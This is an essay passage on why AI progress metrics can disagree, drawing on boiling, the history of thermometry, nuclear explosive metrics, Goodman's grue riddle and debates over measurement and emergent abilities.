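OpenAI's loss curve and the capability indexes give different dates for when its models began to improve faster. Metrics also conflict in physics and engineering. Boiling water shows a jump on one plot but not on another, and a single theory explains both plots. Early thermometers gave conflicting measurements of how steadily things warm up until physicists found a better definition of temperature. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in explosive energy per kilogram but apparently not per dollar, and no better definition would make either the right measure.

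### Boiling

Water at its boiling point under normal atmospheric pressure has a density of 958 kilograms per cubic metre, according to *International Equations for the Saturation Properties of Ordinary Water Substance* (Wagner and Pruss, 1993). Steam at the same temperature has a density of 0.598, about 1,600 times lower. A plot of density against temperature therefore has a true jump at the boiling point.

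Turning the water into steam takes about 2,257 kilojoules of heat per kilogram, and the temperature does not change until all the liquid has gone. A plot against heat added spreads boiling over a range, so the average density of the water and steam together passes through every value between the density of liquid water and that of steam. The table shows this for one kilogram, using the same reference densities.

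| Heat added since boiling began (kJ) | Share turned to steam | Average density (kg/m³) | Volume (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 958 | 1.04 |
| 2.3 | 0.1% | 368 | 2.7 |
| 23 | 1% | 56 | 18 |
| 226 | 10% | 5.9 | 168 |
| 1,128 | 50% | 1.2 | 837 |
| 2,257 | 100% | 0.598 | 1,673 |

Density falls continuously but extremely steeply at first, halving after only 1.4 kilojoules of heat. Volume rises in a straight line during boiling, but its curve has a kink where boiling begins, because liquid water hardly expands as it warms. The slope increases about 4,000-fold at that point, based on the expansion rate and heat capacity in Cengel and Cimbala's *Fluid Mechanics* (2014).

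The jump appears on the temperature plot because every stage of boiling has the same temperature. Physicists do not dismiss it as an artefact, since their theory explains why it has to be there. The theory uses a quantity called free energy:

g = h − T·s,

where h is the enthalpy (the energy content at fixed pressure), T the absolute temperature and s the entropy. At a given temperature and pressure, water settles into whichever state has the lower free energy. At the boiling point, the reference values give −68.6 kilojoules per kilogram for both liquid and steam. One degree higher, the figure for the liquid is about 1.3 lower and the figure for steam about 7.4 lower, so steam wins. One degree below the boiling point, the liquid does.

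The free energies of liquid water and steam, plotted against temperature, cross at the boiling point. Water takes the phase with the lower free energy, so its free energy has a kink there but no jump. The slope of free energy against temperature is minus the entropy, and its slope against pressure is the volume, so entropy and volume jump at the kink. The jump in entropy times the temperature is the latent heat, 2,257 kilojoules per kilogram. Physicists can agree that boiling is a transition without expecting every quantity to jump, but researchers have no agreed theory of this kind for abrupt changes inside neural networks.

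Raising the pressure, unlike changing the axis, can remove the transition itself. At a pressure where water boils at 360 °C, the liquid has a density of 528 kg/m³ and the steam 144 kg/m³, according to Cengel and Cimbala. The two densities become equal at the critical point, at about 374 °C. At still higher pressures, water becomes continuously less dense as it warms, without boiling.

### Thermometers that disagree

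To make a liquid thermometer, one marks the liquid's level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the distance into equal degrees. Liquids expand differently as they warm, so thermometers that use different liquids agree at 0 and 100 but not in between. The table uses readings from NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on a book of the same name by the philosopher Hasok Chang. The hours are for an imaginary bath that warms by 25 degrees an hour on a mercury thermometer.

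| Hours | Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 2 | 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 3 | 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A mercury thermometer shows the bath warming steadily, while a water thermometer shows it warming faster every hour. Water also has almost the same density at 0 °C and 8 °C, with a slight peak between them (Harvey, 1998, *Thermodynamic Properties of Water*). A water thermometer warmed from 0 °C would therefore fall before it rose, so near freezing it is not even an ordinal scale.

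The fixed points were themselves hard to establish. In the 1770s, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water, according to *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026). Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water. The water then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. The temperature of the steam proved to be a more reliable standard.

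Finding out which liquid expands evenly is harder still. We would have to compare each liquid's expansion with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer we already know is right. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. If we infer a hidden quantity X from a visible quantity Y by a law X = f(Y), we cannot test f without some other way of knowing X.

De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which he expected to end up halfway between the two. Water boils at 80 on his scale, so halfway was 40. Mercury read 38.6 there, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, so he favoured mercury. But the method assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, which the chemist John Dalton disputed in 1808. By Harvey's table, De Luc's assumption was very good, since the mixture would end up within a tenth of a degree of 50 °C, but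 the table relies on a temperature scale that De Luc did not have.

### Regnault and Kelvin

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. A body has only one temperature at a time, so a type of thermometer that gives several readings for it cannot be wholly right. Mercury and air thermometers roughly agree up to 100 °C, so the informative tests were at higher temperatures. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 °C and one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C. Two air thermometers with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 °C, up to about 340 °C.

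This test needs almost no theory of heat, but it can only rule out types of thermometer. Several types might each be consistent but disagree with one another. According to Granados Mateo, Regnault had shown that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, without proving them correct.

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on air or any other substance. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued that when heat passes from a hot body to a cold one through a perfect engine, the work done per unit of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever the engine contains. Thomson therefore proposed a scale in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848) on which a unit of heat moving down one degree through such an engine does the same amount of work at any temperature.

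He revised the scale after James Joule's experiments indicated that engines turn some of the heat into work. On the revised scale,

T_hot / T_cold = heat taken in / heat given out,

so a perfect engine that takes in 100 joules and gives out 50 is working between temperatures in the ratio of 2 to 1.

The two definitions give scales with different shapes. In modern terms, a unit of heat that falls through a small interval dT yields work proportional to dT/T, so the 1848 scale's degrees of equal work are equal steps in the logarithm of T. If that scale also read 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water, 50 °C would be about 54 on it, and absolute zero would be infinitely far down. Warming that is steady on the revised scale slows down on the 1848 scale, although neither scale depends on any substance. The revised scale had the advantage of fitting existing instruments. According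 to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, Joule and Thomson's experiments established that it agreed in practice with Regnault's air thermometers.

Physicists thus overcame the disagreement between thermometers. Theory reduced the choice of scale from any increasing function to a few simple ones, and physicists chose between those partly for convenience.

### Prospects for a thermometer of AI

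Lewis hopes that AI measurement might develop as thermometry did, but doubts it. People broadly agree about what is hot and what is cold, but their impressions of AI progress differ widely. Most thermometer liquids expand nearly evenly, whereas AI metrics produce trends with different shapes, such as the exponential in time horizons and the straight line in the ECI. AI also has few outside reference points like freezing and boiling, because people design benchmarks around the models they want to compare. Thermometry took a long time to mature, and AI may not allow that much time.

 

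The difference in shape is probably the least serious of these problems. Thomson's two scales differ by a logarithm, much as the time horizon and the ECI do, and anyone can convert between them. But metrics can't be converted into each other when they rank models in different orders, as pretraining loss and the ECI do with GPT-4.5 and o3. A water thermometer also ranks temperatures in the wrong order near freezing, because water contracts as it warms from 0°C to 4°C.

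The shortage of fixed points also seems serious. Water boils at the same temperature however often people measure it, but developers can train models on a benchmark until a high score no longer means what it used to.

Lewis is hopeful partly because AI models are easy to study. They do not get tired, and researchers can reset them or disable parts of them with fewer moral worries than in experiments on people. The scaling laws for loss are also unusually regular. Lewis speculates that effective compute might be a clue to a counterpart to Carnot's engine, and that researchers might one day break economic work into elementary actions and measure those.

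In a footnote to the same essay, Lewis points out that ten times as much effective compute need not mean ten times the capability. The comparison with Carnot is also imperfect, because his engine was valuable for working the same way whatever substance it used. Effective compute depends on a particular older training method and a particular test text, just as Regnault's scale depended on air.

Regnault's own test would be easier to copy. METR's revision of its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half, was a rough version of it. For a stricter test, two teams could build separate task sets to the same specification and compare the horizons they measure for the same models.

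### Explosives

Some pairs of metrics do not reflect a single hidden quantity. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), part of a series on sudden technological progress, compares explosives by their energy per unit of weight, with TNT as 1. By this measure, Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier exponential rate.

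A rough calculation with standard figures gives nearly the same answer. Per kilogram, gunpowder, from around the year 800, has about 0.5 times the energy of TNT, and the best chemical explosive of 1942 has about 1.8 times, a 3.6-fold gain in some 1,140 years. Fat Man weighed about 4.7 tonnes and released as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT, so it had about 4,300 times the energy of TNT per kilogram, or 2,400 times that of the best chemical explosive. At the old rate, that last gain would take about 6,900 years.

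The number of years depends heavily on the assumed trend, but the jump is enormous in every case. AI Impacts gets more than 3,000 years from either a straight line or an exponential that leaves out gunpowder. With the rough figures above, a straight line gives nearly four million years. AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies rather than to the chain reaction.

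AI Impacts estimates, however, that early nuclear bombs cost more than TNT for the same explosive energy. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb cost $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project across the bombs raises their figure to $111,000 per ton.

These estimates are poor. The cost of a bomb comes from an anecdote in which an officer guessed "about $25 million" just before take-off, and the number of bombs comes from a question-and-answer website. The $111,000 assumes that the project cost $20 billion, but AI Impacts also quotes $26 billion, which would give $144,000. The TNT price comes from hearings on a 1918 bill, but AI Impacts treats it as a 1920 price. Adjusting for inflation from 1918 instead would raise it to roughly $13,800. AI Impacts also compares complete nuclear bombs with TNT that lacks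 the casing and fuse of a conventional bomb.

AI Impacts concludes that nuclear weapons may not have improved cost-effectiveness at all, and says it has too few early prices to measure a jump. The data are still enough to rule out a jump as large as the one in energy per weight. A 2,400-fold improvement on TNT would have meant a cost of about $4 per ton. For the cost to have been that low, the estimate for an additional bomb would have to be thousands of times too high.

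Two thermometers estimate the same quantity, but energy per kilogram and energy per dollar are different quantities, so better data would improve both figures without making them agree. An air force planner with a limited number of aircraft needs to know the energy per kilogram, while a finance ministry needs to know the energy per dollar.

The choice of metric also affects which claims the bomb is evidence against. AI Impacts notes that some plausible theories of continuous progress predict smooth change in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than in energy per kilogram. Nuclear weapons are a clear counterexample to the claim that energy per kilogram always improves gradually, but they hardly count against the same claim about cost-effectiveness.

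## Whether the plotted quantity fixes what is being extrapolated

Two AI metrics may respond to the same underlying quantity, as two thermometers respond to the same temperature, or they may measure different things, like a bomb's energy per kilogram and its energy per dollar. A steady trend in one metric is a reason to expect a steady trend in the other only if the two have something in common. Even with a single metric, a forecaster has to decide which past pattern to extrapolate. Philosophers have studied that decision since the 1950s, using a thought experiment about emeralds.

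### Green and grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far has been green. This seems to support the prediction that the next one will be green too. Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) used an invented word, "grue", to show how much that inference takes for granted. In the version given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science*, an object is grue if it is green and first observed before some future time t, or blue and first observed after t.

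Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but the grue hypothesis implies that emeralds first observed after t will be blue. This doesn't require any emerald to change colour. In his "new riddle of induction", Goodman asked which past regularities we should expect to continue, whereas David Hume had asked why any should.

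Whether a color word has a date in its definition depends on which words one starts with. Goodman showed this in reply to the objection that grue is contrived, using a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first observed before t and green if first observed after it. For someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen, "green" is the word that needs a date: a green object is grue if first observed before t and bleen if first observed after it. *On the role of simplicity in science* (2014) points out that grue is also no less measurable than green.

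Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in none, so when the two conflict, we should project "green". He called predicates that support predictions "projectible". A new term can inherit some entrenchment from an older one, so a recent metric such as the time horizon might inherit some from the familiar idea of duration.

Entrenchment describes how people choose between hypotheses, but it is less clear why the hypotheses they choose should be correct. Bonk (2023) offers a reason in the case of curves in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*. On this account, a straight line seems simple because scientists have used straight lines successfully so often, and a sine wave seems simple to an electrical engineer for the same reason. If judgments of simplicity reflect past success, they are a kind of evidence for the curves they favor.

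Past success can also mislead. Bonk suggests that astronomers may have preferred circles for so long because circles had worked so well for describing the planets, whose orbits turned out to be ellipses.

### One set of numbers, several forecasts

The problem about emeralds also applies to extrapolating from charts. The philosopher W. V. Quine (1964) noted that people seem to assume nature is simple whenever they extrapolate or draw a smooth curve through plotted points. Graham Priest's paper "Gruesome Simplicity" (1976) shows that this assumption does not yield a definite forecast, because transforming the variables changes the predictions one gets from the simplest curve through the same data.

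Suppose a quantity has the values 1, 2 and 4 at times 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting straight line, by the usual method of least squares, passes through the average value of 7/3 at time 1 and rises by 1.5 per unit of time. At time 3 it gives

7/3 + 2 × 1.5 ≈ 5.3.

The base-2 logarithms of the values are 0, 1 and 2. A straight line through those reaches 3 at time 3, and 2³ is 8. Other transformations give other forecasts:

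| Quantity assumed to follow a straight line | Forecast for time 3 |
|---|---|
| Square of the value | 4.7 |
| The value itself | 5.3 |
| Square root of the value | 6.1 |
| Logarithm of the value | 8 |
| Reciprocal of the value | None, because the value becomes infinite at time 2.56 |

How well each line fits the data helps to choose between them, but even an exact fit does not settle the matter. The logarithmic line passes through all three points, while the plain line misses the middle one by a third. Yet two sequences can both begin 1, 2, 4 and then differ. Folding a sheet of paper in half three times gives 2, 4 and then 8 layers, while three straight cuts divide a pancake into at most 2, 4 and then 7 pieces. The pancake's numbers also lie on a straight line if the horizontal axis shows n(n + 1)/2 instead of the number of cuts, n.

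The choice between 7 and 8 depends on what the numbers count. Each fold doubles the existing layers, so a third fold turns 4 layers into 8. A third straight cut can cross each earlier cut only once, so it passes through at most three pieces and raises the total from 4 to at most 7.

Statistical methods that favour simpler hypotheses do not help here. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains the usual argument for them, which is that a flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible results and so gives less to the one that occurs. But the formulas

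layers = 2^(a + bn) and pieces = a + b·n(n + 1)/2

each have two adjustable numbers, a and b. The same work adds that an equation can be simple in one coordinate system and complicated in another. This holds quite generally. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any two different functions, one can choose scales that make the first straight and the second curved, or the reverse.

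### One kind or several

The sequence 1, 2, 4 continues to 8 if it counts the layers of a sheet of paper folded repeatedly in half, but to 7 if it counts the most pieces a pancake can be divided into with each additional straight cut. The right forecast depends on what is being counted. Do loss, accuracy and time horizon all measure the same thing, "AI progress", or does each measure something different?

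The claim that there is one kind can be written as

score of a model on metric k = g_k(c) + error,

where c is the model's underlying capability and g_k is a function that always rises (or always falls, in the case of loss). Each metric may have its own g_k, so one can rise in a straight line while another rises exponentially. But apart from errors, they must all rank the models in the same order.

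Taken strictly, this claim is false of the metrics in use, which don't all rank models in the same order. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores about 12 points lower on the ECI, a gap too large to attribute to error. The claim is much closer to true of the time horizon and the ECI, which mostly agree on the order. It is harder to say what would make two metrics measure the same thing, and philosophers and psychologists have given at least four kinds of answer.

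### A concept for every measure

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it. Measuring a room with a ruler and measuring the distance to a star with light are different operations, so strictly they define two concepts of length. This view, known as operationalism, came partly from Bridgman's own experiments, which reached pressures at which existing gauges stopped working. A new gauge might not continue the old scale, and using the word "pressure" for both would hide the mismatch.

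METR's revision of its tasks raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% without any change to the model. This supports Bridgman's operationalism, under which the old and new tasks define two different quantities. METR itself thinks it is now estimating a slightly different quantity.

However, under strict operationalism, no measurement can be mistaken. If METR included a task with a faulty scoring program, the results would not be wrong, because the faulty procedure would define its own concept. Every small change to the testing software would also create a new quantity, so no trend could include results from both before and after the change.

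Bridgman would reply that two operations can share a name if they give the same results wherever both apply. METR did this kind of check when it retested 14 models on its new tasks. So operationalism is a sensible rule for joining old data to new. But it doesn't help with Priest's problem, because the same operations give both the time horizon and its logarithm, and they cannot determine which of the two a forecaster should extend in a straight line.

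### Shared causes

Realists think measurements can be evidence of something beyond themselves. In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine argued that "green" is projectible because green things are alike in a way that grue things are not. People are born with a rough sense of which things are alike, and science gradually improves on it, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) similarly treats Goodman's riddle as a problem more about the world than about human concepts, and one that analysing language is unlikely to solve.

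The philosopher of science Richard Boyd described a kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Robins, for example, share a shape, a song and a diet because of common descent and interbreeding. Boyd allowed kinds to have loose boundaries, so a robin that cannot sing is still a robin.

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden apply a similar idea to mental tests. They argue that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Heat meets this condition because it makes the mercury in a thermometer expand. The cost of living does not, because it summarizes prices rather than causing them. A capability index might measure something that causes benchmark scores, or it might only summarize them.

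Realism works well for the small network that suddenly learned to add modulo 113. Once Nanda and colleagues knew that the network added by combining rotations, they could choose a measure of that mechanism and explain why it improved gradually while the loss on new sums fell abruptly. Both curves were evidence about the same mechanism, despite their different shapes. But the researchers could identify the mechanism only after training, so they could use it to explain the jump but not to predict it.

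Nobody knows of a comparable mechanism behind general capability in large language models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, but this does not show that such a mechanism exists. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores can be correlated without any general ability. Suppose there are 100 independent skills, and each of two tests draws equally on 60 of them, chosen at random. On average the tests share 36 skills, so their scores have a correlation of about 36/60, or 0.6.

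Boyd's version of realism can accept this, because several mechanisms may hold a cluster together. Extra training computation improves many skills at once, and developers work on many benchmarks at the same time. The resulting trend would be projectible as long as those mechanisms kept working together. For example, if a developer moved computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining, a trend that combined the two might change even though both methods still worked.

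*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) makes the stronger realist claim that emergence consists of a whole network gaining new abilities from interactions among its simple parts, and that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss this. Abilities may well arise in that way, but researchers would still need a metric to find out when one will appear and which curve to extend.

### Order without quantity

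Even if capability is real, it may not be a quantity. Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, points out that a trait can have an order without having amounts. A sergeant outranks a corporal and a corporal outranks a private, but they don't differ by some amount of rank. Stevens had defined measurement as assigning numbers by a rule. Michell argued that this definition let psychologists avoid asking whether abilities have amounts, which is an empirical question.

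One such experiment uses only comparisons of more and less. The success rates below are invented.

| | Task X | Task Y | Task Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Model B | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Model C | 50% | 60% | 80% |

The order is perfectly consistent. C beats B and B beats A on every task, and all three models find X the hardest task and Z the easiest. Now suppose that success depends on the sum of a model's ability and a task's easiness, through any curve that always rises. Model A does better on Y than B does on X, and B does better on Z than C does on Y, so

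A + Y > B + X and B + Z > C + Y.

Adding these and cancelling B and Y from both sides gives

A + Z > C + X.

But A scores 40% on Z and C scores 50% on X. No set of numbers for ability and easiness can therefore produce this table, whatever the curve. The test is called double cancellation, and it comes from work that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964. It applies to models with a shared slope, such as the one Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's results. (Epoch AI lets the slope vary between benchmarks, so its index would need a different test.)

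Borsboom and Mellenbergh objected in 2004 that psychologists already test whether abilities are quantities, because item response models can fail to fit the data. Michell replied that if answers depended only on ability, with no random error, each person would pass every question up to some level of difficulty and fail every harder one. The results would then give only an order. All the information about the size of the gaps between levels of ability comes from the error, and it would be odd if removing error left us knowing less about a real quantity.

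The reply is somewhat persuasive for AI, because agents that attempt the same task several times usually succeed every time or fail every time. It applies less to time horizons, because their spacing comes from how long people take to complete the tasks.

Michell's view matters most for the claim that AI capabilities sped up in 2024, which rests partly on a bend in the ECI. A smooth change of scale can't remove a bend, but if capability only ranks models, the change doesn't have to be smooth. Multiplying all the gaps below the bend by 15/8, the ratio of the two slopes, would keep the ranking and make the line straight. On this view, the question of whether capability sped up has no answer, even though the ECI did speed up.

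This requirement is too strict if it means that researchers should wait for proof before treating capability as a quantity. Physicists treated temperature as a quantity long before Thomson gave it an absolute scale, and learned a great deal by doing so. Michell could accept that history because physicists tested their thermometers in ways that could have exposed faults, and some thermometers failed. AI researchers could test existing results for double cancellation, but they would need many attempts at each task to tell a real violation from noise.

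### Narrower questions

Lewis considers replacing questions about general capability with narrower ones. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at recorded incidents, insurance premiums and tests of hacking ability. These indicators are imperfect, but most have meaningful units, and several can bear on the same question. For broad questions about AI's effects, Lewis thinks economic figures such as unemployment are the least bad choice, because people already care about them.

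Even narrower questions can depend on a choice of metric. For example, the success rate that OpenAI reports for its research agents depends on which tasks researchers give them, and even "research tasks of two to four hours" may group together tasks that don't belong together. But disagreements about narrower metrics are easier to resolve. OpenAI could give every new model the same past tasks, while nobody could do the equivalent for capability as a whole.

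Lewis stops short of saying that "capability" means nothing beyond the various measures of it. If that were so, no measure of it could be a bad one. Yet it would clearly be a mistake to define musicianship as the speed at which someone can play notes. Nobody has a precise definition of musicianship, but claims that use a vague word can still be true or false.

Lewis adds that people can often compare gaps as well as rank things. Most would agree that the United States differs more from North Korea than from Iceland in how democratic it is. Such comparisons give more information than an ordinal scale but less than an interval scale.

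Intuitions about AI progress are enough to reject minutes as a measure of how clever a model is, because the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was plainly smaller than all the progress before it. They don't settle whether to use the ECI or a slightly curved version of it. This middle position seems the most defensible of the four, though the intuitions it relies on differ far more than intuitions about hot and cold.

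### What the mirage argument assumes

In their mirage argument, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate accuracy on an L-token answer as p^L, where p is the probability that each token is correct. A natural interpretation is that error per token is the real quantity and accuracy is a distorted measure of it.

The formula can also be run backwards:

p = accuracy^(1/L).

Someone who started with whole-answer accuracy could say that p, the success rate per digit, distorts the trend. If accuracy on five-digit answers rose evenly from 20% to 40% to 60%, p would rise from 72% to 83% to 90%, making steady progress look as if it were slowing. The two metrics are symmetrical, like green and grue, because each can be defined in terms of the other.

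A realist can defend error per token as the real measure by pointing to causes. Language models write one token at a time, and pretraining adjusts them to make each correct token more probable, so whole answers result from token probabilities and not the other way round. This shows that tokens are basic to how models write, but not that they are basic to arithmetic. The network that learned to add by combining rotations, for example, did not work with digits. The realist would need evidence about how the model adds before calling error per token the real measure of addition.

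The argument needs this assumption only for its strongest conclusion, that nothing abrupt happened in the models. Even without the assumption, if the same outputs show a jump under one metric and none under another, the jump alone is little evidence that the model changed abruptly inside. By the same reasoning, a smooth curve for error per token is little evidence that the change was gradual.

Forecasting does not require the assumption either. Predicting accuracy from error per token requires error per token to be projectible, which researchers can test by making predictions and checking them. The more cautious conference version of the paper requires only the weaker conclusion, although the word "mirage" in the title suggests the stronger one.

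### Which similarities count

Whether most past AI trends were continuous depends on which trends are counted. A list of pretraining losses would consist mostly of smooth curves, at least until 2026, while a list of single tasks, like the one Lourie and colleagues examined, would consist mostly of irregular ones. People who argue from the record of AI as a whole that the next trend will probably be continuous therefore still have to choose which trends belong in that record.

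Goodman's essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) argues that we cannot make such choices by similarity alone, because any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. Which bags at an airport check-in are most alike depends on who is comparing them and why. A bystander may notice their shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about where they are going.

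Whether two AI models count as similar depends on how they are compared. GPT-4o and o1 have similar loss but are 15 points apart on a capability index. Epoch AI grouped models by training method when it drew separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. Drawing a single line through all the models treats them as one series.

Later data can test these judgments, as in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves. For the values 1, 2 and 4, a fourth value of 7.9 would count heavily against the plain straight line, and one of 5.4 against the exponential. How forecasts are scored still depends slightly on the scale. If the fourth value were 6.6, the line would be closer in absolute terms, missing by 1.27 while the exponential missed by 1.4. But the exponential would be closer in ratio, since it would be too high by a factor of 1.21 and the line too low by a factor of 1.24. The two scores disagree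 only if the value falls between about 6.53 and 6.67, so forecasters who prefer different scales can usually agree on which forecast did better.

No such test can rule out a break that hasn't happened yet. If emeralds are still green after time t, a new version of grue with a later t fits the evidence as well as the old one did before t. Good forecasts in the past support new ones only if the new cases resemble the old in the respects that mattered.

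A forecast of almost no change in OpenAI's loss curve, for example, did well for nearly three years and then failed badly in 2026. If the company did have a backlog of unreleased research, an insider who knew this would have had good reason to distrust the forecast despite its record.
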